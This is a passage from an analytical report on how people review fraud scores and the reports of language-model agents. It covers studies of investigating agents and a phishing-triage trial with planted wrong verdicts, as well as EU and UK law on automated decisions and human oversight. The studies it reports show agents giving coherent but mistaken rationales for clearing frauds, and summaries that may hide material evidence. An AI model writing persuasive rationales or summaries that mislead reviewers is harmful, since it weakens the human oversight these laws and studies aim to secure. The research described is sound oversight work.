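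An interpretable model may make its faults easier to find, but the evidence is thin. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals with the help of an explainable boosting machine, the kind of model Amsterdam used for Smart Check. The researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made odd predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind. Participants saw curves showing how each factor affected the model's predictions, knew the model was imperfect and practised with feedback. Their predictions were then off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. But they correctly identified where the model went wrong only about a third of the time, compared with one in six by guessing. They may have beaten the model mostly because they knew that people dislike cycling in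 strong wind. Every participant saw the curves, so the experiment cannot show how much the curves helped. Reviewers of fraud scores can seldom rely on such strong common sense. A persuasive written rationale from a language model, the subject of the next section, could also make a faulty score harder to doubt.

### Explanations for the person with the score

None of these experiments tested whether an explanation helps people overturn a wrong decision about themselves. An explanation that shows six inputs may be enough for an analyst working through a queue, but a buyer whose payment the retailer declined because of an error in a seventh input would never learn of the error.

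The form of the explanation matters too. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under EU data protection law, includes a SHAP chart for a rejected loan applicant. The chart starts from an average score of 0.7 for good credit and shows how the applicant's details lowered it to 0.32. The applicant can learn from this which details counted most and correct any that are wrong. The chart does not show what the applicant would have to change to get the loan, or whether it was fair to use those details.

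An explanation that did not help the analysts could still help a buyer. The analyst can see that the two addresses differ but has to guess why, while the buyer knows. A retailer could test this by telling some declined buyers the reasons and sending others a standard message, then counting how many honest buyers in each group got their payment through. It would also have to count the fraudsters whose payments went through, since they would receive the same explanation.

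## Language-model agents that investigate flagged cases and write the reasons

The fraud analysts in the last section saw a list of inputs that had raised or lowered a score, but still had to look into the buyer's history themselves. In a newer arrangement, a language-model agent does much of that work. The agent is a language model that can call tools, such as database searches, and use the results to choose its next search. A conventional model first scores the case. The agent then gathers records and writes a recommendation with reasons, and a person approves or rejects it.

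A reviewer given a score and a file has to work out what happened. When an agent has already written a report, the reviewer instead has to notice what is wrong with it or missing from it, perhaps without having read the records.

### How an agent investigates a card payment

*FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes the Fraud Investigation Assistant, a system of this kind for credit card fraud. After a detection model flags a payment, five agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini share the work.

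1. A coordinating agent receives the payment and the findings of any earlier rounds. In the researchers' example, an earlier round found that the purchase took place 500 miles from the cardholder's home.
2. The coordinating agent plans the next enquiry, which is whether the cardholder made other distant purchases in the past week.
3. A coding agent writes and runs a program that retrieves the week's purchases and draws them on a map.
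4. A vision agent examines the map and reports two clusters, one near home and one near the flagged purchase.
5. The coordinating agent adds this to the file. It then starts another round, here to look more closely at both places, or stops if no further enquiry seems likely to change its assessment.
6. A report agent writes up every step, then cuts the report down to the evidence it rates as most important. The analyst receives the short version.
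7. A "detective" agent reads the report and classifies the payment as fraudulent or legitimate.

The researchers tested the system on 500 payments from each of two datasets, half of them fraudulent. On the first dataset, it caught 98.4 per cent of the frauds and wrongly classified 2.4 per cent of the legitimate payments as fraud. At those rates, an agent given the 2,000 referrals in the first section's worked example would leave about 38 honest people under suspicion, compared with the 800 left by the human reviewer.

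However, both datasets are simulated, and the database held everything the agent needed. An insurance adjuster often needs a fact that nobody has recorded yet, such as what a garage found under the bonnet.

Shuster and colleagues also used the system on the 1,500 payments, out of about half a million, that were closest to the detection model's cut-off. The share of all frauds caught rose from 68.0 to 74.3 per cent in one dataset and from 68.7 to 79.0 per cent in the other. The detective agent's verdict was final in these tests, with no human reviewer.

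The researchers had no fraud expert to judge the evidence, so they asked two other language models to rate it. Both rated all of it as relevant and consistent with the rest of the report. But they rated the long version rather than the short one the analyst gets, so we can't tell from the ratings whether shortening it removes something important. Consistency is also a questionable criterion in an investigation, because the fact that clears a customer often conflicts with the other evidence.

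### When the agent overruled the classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested whether an agent's verdict is better than the score it starts from. The data came from PaySim, a simulated mobile money service with 6.4 million transactions, 0.13 per cent of them fraudulent. Sharma found that the simulator had left an arithmetical pattern in the senders' balances that revealed nearly every fraud, and removed those fields. Such patterns are one reason to be wary of near-perfect results on simulated data, including those of Shuster and colleagues.

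The classifier was a gradient boosting model, like Rotterdam's. Sharma added graph features, which describe an account's place in the network of transfers, such as how many different people have paid into it. These features did not improve the ranking of transactions overall. But when Sharma planted fraud rings of five accounts each, the model with graph features caught all 39 of the rings' test transactions, while the model without them caught 30. Other transfers from the same rings were in the training data, so the test does not show that the features would expose a ring absent from that data.

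The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024 that is well behind the best models of 2026. It investigated 60 transactions with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. Four tools gave it each transaction's details, the score with its five largest SHAP values, the graph features, and its distance from known fraudulent and legitimate examples. The agent could return "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", with written reasons, and its verdict replaced the classifier's.

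The classifier alone, with a cut-off of 0.5, was right about 43 of the 60 transactions, and the agent was right about 39. They disagreed on eight, all of which the classifier labelled fraud and the agent labelled "not fraud". The agent was wrong about six of these, which were frauds, and right about the other two. Chance alone would produce a split at least this bad for the agent about one time in seven, so the study does not establish that the agent was worse than the classifier, but it gives no evidence that the agent was better.

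One of the six was a cash withdrawal of 411,566.70. The money went to an account that had started empty and had received transfers from nine senders. The classifier's score was 0.677, and the two largest SHAP values pointed towards fraud. In its rationale, the agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious. It then concluded that the withdrawal was legitimate, because the nearest legitimate example was 0.014 away and the nearest fraudulent one was 0.072 away.

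The same comparison appeared in all eight disagreements, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If there are many more legitimate examples than fraudulent ones, the nearest legitimate example will usually be closer to the transaction than the nearest fraudulent one, whether or not the transaction is fraudulent.

All eight rationales were coherent, and Sharma concludes that they were a source of misplaced confidence. The study included no analysts, so this is an inference about how people would react. The study does show that a reader could not have used the quality of the writing to tell the two good departures from the six bad ones.

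Sharma points out that all the agent's tools drew on the same data as the classifier, so the agent had no independent evidence. An agent that can search a cardholder's past purchases can add such evidence if the score did not already use those purchases.

The agent also never chose "escalate", though the 60 transactions were designed to be hard. Sharma therefore tried a fixed rule that sends a case to a person when the agent disagrees with a score of at least 0.65 or at most 0.35. The rule sent two cases to a person, both of which the agent had got wrong, but missed the agent's other 19 errors. Sharma devised the rule after seeing the same 60 cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

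### Relying on the score or on the story

A reviewer of that withdrawal would have been right to rely on the score but not on the rationale. Sharma suggests that researchers measure reliance on each separately, since a reviewer can be properly sceptical of a score and still accept a well-written rationale for it.

The agent's written reasons will usually support the score, and a reviewer may then count the same evidence twice. Suppose a referred claim has a 20 per cent chance of being fraudulent, and an independent investigator recommends pursuing 80 per cent of fraudulent claims and 20 per cent of honest ones. The investigator's recommendation to pursue this claim raises the chance of fraud to 50 per cent. If an agent recommends pursuing every claim with a high score, its recommendation leaves the chance at 20 per cent, even if its reasons are persuasive and its report looks the same to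 the reviewer as the investigator's.

Researchers could separate reliance on the score from reliance on the rationale by showing reviewers the same scores with different rationales, some deliberately wrong, and seeing which decisions change. A trial by Microsoft came fairly close to this design.

### 167 analysts and a phishing queue

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that sorts reports of phishing, emails that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Microsoft's employees had reported all the emails in the trial. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside the company, whom Bono assigned at random to three groups:

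- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Blind group (59) saw the emails that the agent had judged malicious first, but did not know this and saw no verdicts.
- The Aware group (56) had the same order as the Blind group, with the agent's verdict on the screen and a short written rationale in a file next to the evidence.

Each analyst classified 25 emails, five of which were malicious. The agent had made no mistakes on the real emails, so Bono planted two errors in each queue by giving one malicious email a verdict of "not malicious" and one harmless email a verdict of "malicious". The false rationales were plausible. For instance, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 came with the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Aware analysts knew that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were correct about 80 per cent of the time and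 its "not malicious" verdicts about 95 per cent.

| | Control | Aware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on malicious emails, agent right | 82% | 88% |
| Correct on harmless emails, agent right | 65% | 86% |
| Correct on malicious emails, agent wrong | 83% | 54% |
| Correct on harmless emails, agent wrong | 52% | 46% |
| Correct on the whole queue | 68% | 83% |
| Minutes per malicious email | 1.9 | 2.8 |
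| Minutes per harmless email | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Minutes for the whole queue | 57 | 51 |

The accuracy for the whole queue can be calculated from the four rows above it. Bono labels the times as seconds per email, but they add up only if they are in minutes and the last row is the total for 25 emails.

Both groups caught about four in five malicious emails. The Aware group did better overall because it raised false alarms on about 16 per cent of harmless emails, compared with 36 per cent for the other group. Even so, an analyst who followed every verdict would have been right 92 per cent of the time.

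When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46 per cent of Aware analysts missed the threat, compared with 17 per cent of the Control group. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54 per cent of Aware analysts agreed, while 48 per cent of Control analysts reached the same wrong answer unaided. Bono takes the second result as evidence that analysts do not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. But each analyst saw only one such email, and the data are compatible with an error rate among Aware analysts anywhere from 13 percentage points lower to 25 points higher than in the Control group.

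In Sharma's study, every time the agent disagreed with the classifier, it cleared the case. Microsoft's analysts were worst at questioning this kind of verdict. A fraud unit's analysts might never see these cases if its system works like Microsoft's product, which normally closes the reports it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst.

That filtering accounts for most of the benefit Bono reports. If the agent were perfect and malicious emails made up their real share of about 12 per cent, analysts who saw only flagged emails would find 6.5 times as many threats per minute as the Control group. With 20 per cent malicious emails and a less accurate agent, the factor falls to 3.1. By comparing the Aware and Blind groups, Bono attributes 83 per cent of the gain to the shorter queue and 17 per cent to the verdicts and reasons. The queue's large share is unsurprising, because without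 the agent an analyst has to open an average of between eight and nine emails to find a malicious one.

The Blind group's results appear only in that calculation, without separate figures for accuracy or time. Those figures could have shown why Aware analysts missed so many wrongly cleared emails. The verdict or the rationale may have swayed them, though some may never have opened the rationale. The order of the emails may also have contributed, since the wrongly cleared ones came after the run of suspicious ones. Order may also partly explain why Aware analysts spent extra time on malicious emails, because people are slower at the start of an unfamiliar task.

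Phishing triage also differs from fraud investigation. Most of the evidence about an email is in the email itself, so an analyst can decide within minutes, and experts can establish the right answer afterwards. A wrong accusation usually does the sender little harm, and the trial's scoring reflected this by giving four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one. An adjuster scored this way would have an incentive to pursue honest claimants.

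The analysts were also new to the agent, could not escalate cases, and were shown mistakes that the agent had not made itself. An agent's own mistakes might be easier to spot if its reasoning is muddled, or harder to spot if it tailors its reasons to the case.

### Explanations that nobody can check

Reviewers would benefit from knowing whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the result. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines this for language models that flag unusual days in employees' computer records, such as a day when someone copied confidential files before leaving. The score measures how poorly the model predicts the text of a day's log. The explanation names "features", which are patterns of neuron activity inside the model that are stronger on days of misuse.

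To test an explanation, Angdembay removed the features and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Angdembay compared this with the effect of a control, which changed the model's internal state in a way that resembled the removal as closely as possible but kept the features. If the removal has a larger effect than the control, the features probably matter.

For some cases, no acceptable control could exist under the test's rules. One detector had a control for only 3 of 600 cases. Software could still list features for the other 597, but this test could not show that those features were related to the score. Angdembay recommends that audits report which cases the test leaves out, since a suspected worker's case may be among them.

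Even where a control existed, the result depended on how the researcher measured resemblance. Each measure gives every neuron a weight, and Angdembay calculated how far the weights must move before the features' apparent effect disappears:

tipping radius = 2 × |effect| / (|c₁| + |c₂| + … )

where each c is the rate at which the effect changes as one neuron's weight changes, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the effect is 4 units and there are four neurons, with rates of 6, −6, 4 and −4. The radius is 8 / 20 = 0.4. Changing the relative weight of any two neurons by a factor of no more than about 1.5 (e to the power 0.4) could then wipe out the effect.

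In 33 of 34 runs, the radius was at most 18 per cent of the distance between two standard measures, and moving that far removed at least 58 per cent of the effect or reversed it. Random changes of the same size usually left most of the effect intact, so an ordinary robustness check would not have revealed the problem. However, most runs used general-purpose models, and the effects in the specially trained detectors were often too small to measure.

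Another, simpler fault was that the scores partly reflected who the worker was, because they included the model's errors in predicting profile details, such as a person's place in the organisation. With those errors included, an insider's days of misuse outscored the same person's normal days 68 per cent of the time. This rose to 85 per cent when Angdembay counted only the errors in predicting behaviour.

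These explanations describe how a model works internally, while an agent writes its reasons in ordinary prose. A fraud unit could check those reasons in a similar way, by withholding the evidence the agent cites and running the agent again. If Sharma's agent had still returned "not fraud" without the distances to earlier examples, the reason it gave would have been wrong.

### What tax authorities and insurers leave to people

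By late 2026, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was piloting an agent for possible fraud cases. According to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026), machine-learning models flag unusual returns, which the agency compares with other data to find those at high risk of fraud or identity theft. Jim Clifford, the official leading this work, wants the agent to read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, "build a case" and hand it to an employee for a decision. He described the agent's role as clerical and did not say when it would be deployed.

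The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, plans a similar division of labour. Ingham (2026), in *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services*, reports that Salesforce's agents will handle routine administration, sort enquiries and pass complex cases to specialists, while Quantexa's tools give caseworkers real-time risk scores. Salesforce, which is selling the system, says trained staff will remain part of every taxpayer decision.

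Insurance publications also describe people as still making the decisions. Examples include *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions* (Davis, 2026) and *Claims AI’s safest first win* (Kiernan Green, 2026), which recommends using AI to assemble the facts of a claim. Some suppliers are more ambitious. *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that CLARA Analytics was marketing "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex injury claims. Firm public evidence of a named insurer using such an agent on suspected fraud was still hard to find.

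Clerical work and judgement are harder to separate than these accounts suggest, because whoever summarises a reply also decides what to leave out. Kerry Thornhill gives a hypothetical example in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026). A taxpayer whose return is on hold explains that she has moved, and encloses a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent's summary reads "address documents provided", and an employee working through a queue leaves the hold in place. The taxpayer cannot tell whether anyone read the employer's letter. Thornhill notes that FedScoop does not specify in its article whether employees will receive the original pages or only the summary.

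Clifford hopes to extend the agent to other parts of the agency once it has proved effective. In audits of refundable credits, a poor summary could make an adequate reply look insufficient. The IRS would then withhold the credit and, under the current way of counting audits, record the case as a success.

Employees may have little time to check the evidence behind the summary. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its staff in 2025 and that hiring has barely changed the total since. The Treasury's inspector general also found no testing documents for four of the five IRS uses of AI it examined, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026), although that finding does not concern the new agent.

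If each sentence of a summary linked to the page it was based on, an employee could check what the summary includes, but the links would not show what it omits. To find omissions, the IRS could give a random sample of replies to employees who have not seen the summaries, and count how often their decisions differ from those of colleagues who have.

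## What the law counts as human review

If an official approves an agent's summary without opening the letters behind it, it is doubtful whether the official made the decision. This matters because people have more rights against an automated decision than against a human one. European courts have faced the same question about decisions based on scores.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, in practice bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that change a person's legal position or affect them "similarly significantly". The ban applies even if nobody invokes it. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

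Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to put an employee at the end of the process. The EU's data protection authorities foresaw this. Under their guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

A German case then tested what happens when someone else makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

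The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, continue or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. An insurer that buys fraud scores from a supplier could leave its customers in the same position. The argument is weaker for an organisation that builds its own score, since it can explain the calculation, but the court's broad reading of "decision" could still apply.

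As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The same score could therefore count as a decision or only as information, depending on how each organisation uses it.

### Is a referral serious enough?

Suppose the insurer in the first section's worked example refuses every claim its reviewer does not clear. The reviewer cleared 840 of the 2,000 referred claims, so a high score led to refusal in 58 per cent of cases, well short of "almost all". On these figures, the reviewer probably made the decision to refuse.

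A higher figure would be harder to interpret. If 95 per cent of referred claims were fraudulent, a careful reviewer would refuse about 95 per cent of them, but a careless one who followed the score might do the same. To show that its staff did not simply follow the score, the insurer would need evidence of how they reached their decisions, such as assessments they recorded before seeing the score.

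The insurer refers every claim above the cut-off to a reviewer and none below it, so the score alone determines who comes under scrutiny. Whether Article 22 applies to the referral therefore depends mainly on whether being investigated affects a person "similarly significantly". US insurance regulators have also left unclear whether a referral has a direct impact on consumers.

An insurer could argue that an investigation leaves the claimant's legal position unchanged and that many claimants are cleared within days. If an investigation were serious enough to fall under Article 22, the ban on automated decisions would arguably also cover a computer that draws names for random tax audits, even though random selection treats everyone alike. It would perhaps also cover most software that sorts a queue.

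The opposing argument rests on how a referral affects people. In the United States, the IRS usually freezes a tax credit before an employee has weighed any evidence about the family. Rotterdam's investigators visited welfare recipients at home. Recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the regulation, states that a decision "may include a measure", which is broad enough to cover an investigation. It also says that a law may authorise fraud and tax-evasion monitoring under an exception to the ban. Mentioning such monitoring would be unnecessary if it could never fall under the ban, although the drafters may have been thinking only of automatic refusals.

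Whether a referral meets the test probably depends on what it leads to. A frozen payment or a home visit can affect a family at least as much as the refusal of a loan. A desk check that the claimant never notices, or a one-day delay to a small payment, probably does not meet the test. Most insurance investigations fall between these cases, and a claimant may wait weeks for money to replace a car.

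If a referral does meet the test, a tax authority needs a law that authorises automated selection. An insurer could try to show that automated selection is necessary to perform its contracts, but would have to explain why its staff could not select the cases. Claimants would also have the right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. They could therefore demand human review, which the insurer could also cite in its own defence.

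### SyRI: a secret model and a risk report

A Dutch court considered the effect of a referral in a case about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a government system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Local councils, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies could ask the minister of social affairs to link their records, including data on people's work, fines, taxes, property and housing. This produced "risk reports" on people or companies worth investigating.

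The bodies that requested the analysis could use a report for up to two years, and police and prosecutors could also ask for it. The government did not notify the people concerned, but anyone who asked could find out from a register whether a report about them existed.

The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), considered that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though the report itself had no legal consequences. The court left open whether SyRI made automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. It decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life whether or not a person reviews the output.

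The government had kept SyRI's risk model and its indicators secret. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

The legislation was struck down even though human investigation followed the risk report. An investigator could find out whether a particular person had committed fraud, but not whether the model had selected people fairly. Between 2008 and 2014, 19 of the 21 completed projects using SyRI or its predecessors concentrated on particular neighbourhoods, so an investigator in one of those 19 would have seen no comparable files from elsewhere in the city.

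### What an explanation must contain

The SyRI ruling left open how much an organisation must tell a person about their score. The question arose in an Austrian case, after a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy.

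An expert appointed in the case wanted the agency to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the agency had told the truth.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must show concisely and intelligibly which personal data the organisation used and how, even if the model is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

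The court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Claim A in the first section scored 70, of which 50 points came from how soon the claim followed the start of the policy. With a cut-off of 60, the insurer would not have referred the claim if the timing indicator had been below 80 instead of 100. The insurer could tell the claimant how many months after the start of the policy the claim would have had to come to avoid referral, which a SHAP list does not show.

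Such an answer would also tell a fraudster how long to wait before claiming. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In the UK, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights similarly examined the benefits department's classified material, but it could not decide what claimants were allowed to see.

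A tax authority can also keep its score secret under national laws that restrict access to information, which Article 23 of the GDPR allows for purposes including taxation, social security and crime prevention. The ruling concerned trade secrets and other people's data, but its case-by-case reasoning may still influence courts here because these restrictions must be necessary and proportionate.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions under Article 22. If an insurer's reviewer really makes the decision, and the referral itself does not affect the claimant seriously enough to count as such a decision, the claimant may have no right under this provision to learn why the score was high.

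### Which fraud scores the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight, among other duties, for systems used for purposes it classifies as high-risk. Unlike Article 22, it applies in the same way whether or not a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

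A supplier can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. According to the draft, scoring or ranking cases will probably not count as a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles individuals, for instance by predicting their behaviour from personal data, never qualifies for the exemption.

The classification depends on a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. The table shows how that list, and the Commission's draft interpretation of it, apply to the kinds of fraud score described in earlier sections.

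| What the score is used for | High-risk? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagging benefit applications | Yes | A flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal, even if a caseworker decides |
| Detecting fraud in credit applications | No | The entry on creditworthiness has an exception for financial fraud |
| Checking motor or home insurance claims | No | The insurance entry covers only life and health insurance |
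| Checking health insurance claims | No | The entry covers risk assessment and pricing, not claims |
| Selecting tax returns for administrative checks | Generally no | The law-enforcement entry excludes administrative work |
| Profiling suspects in criminal tax investigations | Yes | The law-enforcement entry covers profiling in criminal investigations |

Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's welfare models would therefore be high-risk. Most of the insurance and tax scores in earlier sections would not be, although a referral based on them can also delay a payment.

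The credit exception applies when fraud detection is the system's main intended use, so a bank cannot exempt a credit score by adding a fraud check. Similarly, a pricing system for life or health insurance remains high-risk even if it can also detect fraud, unless the fraud feature is really a separate system.

Recital 58 of the Act refers to systems "provided for by Union law" for detecting fraud in the offering of financial services. It therefore gives no general exemption for fraud scores, although the European Commission cites it as confirming that fraud detection should not be high-risk in general. A motor insurer does not need an exemption, because motor claims are not on the Act's high-risk list. The recital does not cover a benefit agency's assessment of someone's entitlement to welfare, because that is not offering a financial service.

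Recital 59 removes tax authorities' systems "specifically intended to be used for administrative proceedings" from the law-enforcement category, but they can still fall into other categories. If a tax authority also pays benefits, as the Dutch one does, its score for benefit applications can be high-risk.

The boundary can look arbitrary. In its draft, the Commission excludes tax remission from the benefits category because it is not a benefit as such. A government could help a low-paid parent through either a monthly benefit or a lower tax bill. A fraud score would be high-risk if applied to the benefit but probably not if applied to the tax reduction, even if it used the same indicators and delayed the same amount of money.

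The Act may also not apply to simple scores, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Senegal's score uses weights that its designers set by judgement, so the Act would probably not apply to it if an EU country adopted it. The Act might apply to a trained model, even one whose weights are just as easy to read. The GDPR covers both kinds of score when they process personal data.

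Language-model agents raise a further difficulty because a caseworker may read only their summaries of the evidence. The draft exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefit decision only if the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It also assesses linked agents as one system when their combined output materially influences a decision, so a supplier could not avoid the duties by splitting an investigation into small tasks.

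The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include benefit fraud scores, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Systems already in use on those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A welfare agency that introduced a score in November 2027 and left it unchanged could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

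### What Article 14 requires of a reviewer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
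- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These requirements are more specific than Article 22 of the GDPR, but they concern reviewers' ability to oversee the system rather than the results of their reviews. An agency could train its staff about automation bias and give them a button to override the score, and they could still miss most of the score's errors. The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial knew how often the agent's verdicts were right and still missed many of its errors. Green's objection that people often cannot do what oversight policies expect of them also applies here.

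A separate duty to test accuracy covers only the model. An agency would have to test the model and reviewer together to find out whether Article 14 was working.

Blind review does not fit easily with Article 14. Reviewers at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) do not see the risk score or know that it exists. This protects them from automation bias better than a warning would, but it also means they cannot interpret or override the score. An EU agency that copied this design could argue that hiding the score is an appropriate measure. It could then give the oversight role to a second person who sees the scores, the control sample and the reviewers' results, because Article 14 does not require the person who oversees the system to decide each case.

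Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills the gap in the GDPR's right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human reviewer made the decision.

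A welfare claimant whose caseworker relied on a score could use this right, but a motorist whose insurer relied on one could not, because the insurer's score is not high-risk. EU or national law can also restrict the right, and a fraud unit may well ask for a restriction. Even when the right applies, an explanation of the system's role need not reveal much. For example, "The system flagged your application, and an employee then checked your income" could describe that role accurately without saying which indicators had raised the score.

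### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with new rules, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can specify in regulations what does and does not count.

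The Act also relaxes the ban, so an organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity.

They also remain for organisations that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a legal basis that the Act created for purposes such as preventing crime. An insurer that used this basis for its fraud score could not refuse claims without meaningful human involvement. Where the restrictions don't apply, an insurer whose human review turns out to be a formality may only have to provide the safeguards. An EU insurer in the same position would have broken the law unless an exception applied.

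In guidance on AI that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and take additional factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The ICO advises organisations to record how often reviewers accept and reject the system's output. If reviewers routinely agree with it and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated.

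This is a better approach than looking at the rate of agreement alone, because reviewers may agree often with a score that is usually right. But the records have to show more than whether the reviewer accepted each recommendation. In an earlier example, two reviewers each followed 85 of 100 recommendations, but one made 95 correct decisions and the other made 71. A log of acceptances and rejections would make them look identical. Written reasons would help, though a reviewer can write a reason after deciding to follow the score. Planting known anomalies and sampling decision logs, as the European Data Protection Supervisor proposes, would produce stronger evidence.

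DWP's reviewers probably meet the UK test when they decline an advance, because they judge the request without knowing the score and are free to approve it. But no person is involved when the model selects a request for review, which again raises the question of whether selection itself has a "similarly significant" effect. It typically delays the request by a day, which is short for most purposes but perhaps not for someone who needs the advance to buy food.

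### The tests side by side

None of these laws fully specifies what a reviewer of fraud scores must do. The table restates each legal test in practical terms, so some entries are inferred from the law rather than taken from its wording.

| Legal test | What the reviewer must see | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must be free to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | All the relevant data, not only the score | How to judge the case on its merits | Depart from the score in practice, not only on paper |
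| Explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The personal data behind the score | How those data affected the result, in plain terms | Tell the person, and reconsider if they contest the decision |
| Article 8, as applied to SyRI | For an outside reviewer, the model and its indicators | How the system selects people | Report or stop an unjustified intrusion |
| AI Act Article 14 | The output and a means of interpreting it | The system's limits and the risk of automation bias | Override the output or stop using the system |
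| UK meaningful involvement | The available data and any additional factors | How much of the decision comes from profiling | Change the result |

The tests can give different results for the same review, as the Dutch childcare benefits case shows. The officials who checked applications had the file and could release the money, so on a generous reading they might have passed the UK test. But they did not know why an application had scored highly, so they could not have interpreted the output as Article 14 requires, or given a parent the explanation described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Under Article 22, a court could have found that the officials decided who received the money but that the choice of whose payment to hold up was fully automated. Under Article 8, it could have examined the nationality indicator itself.
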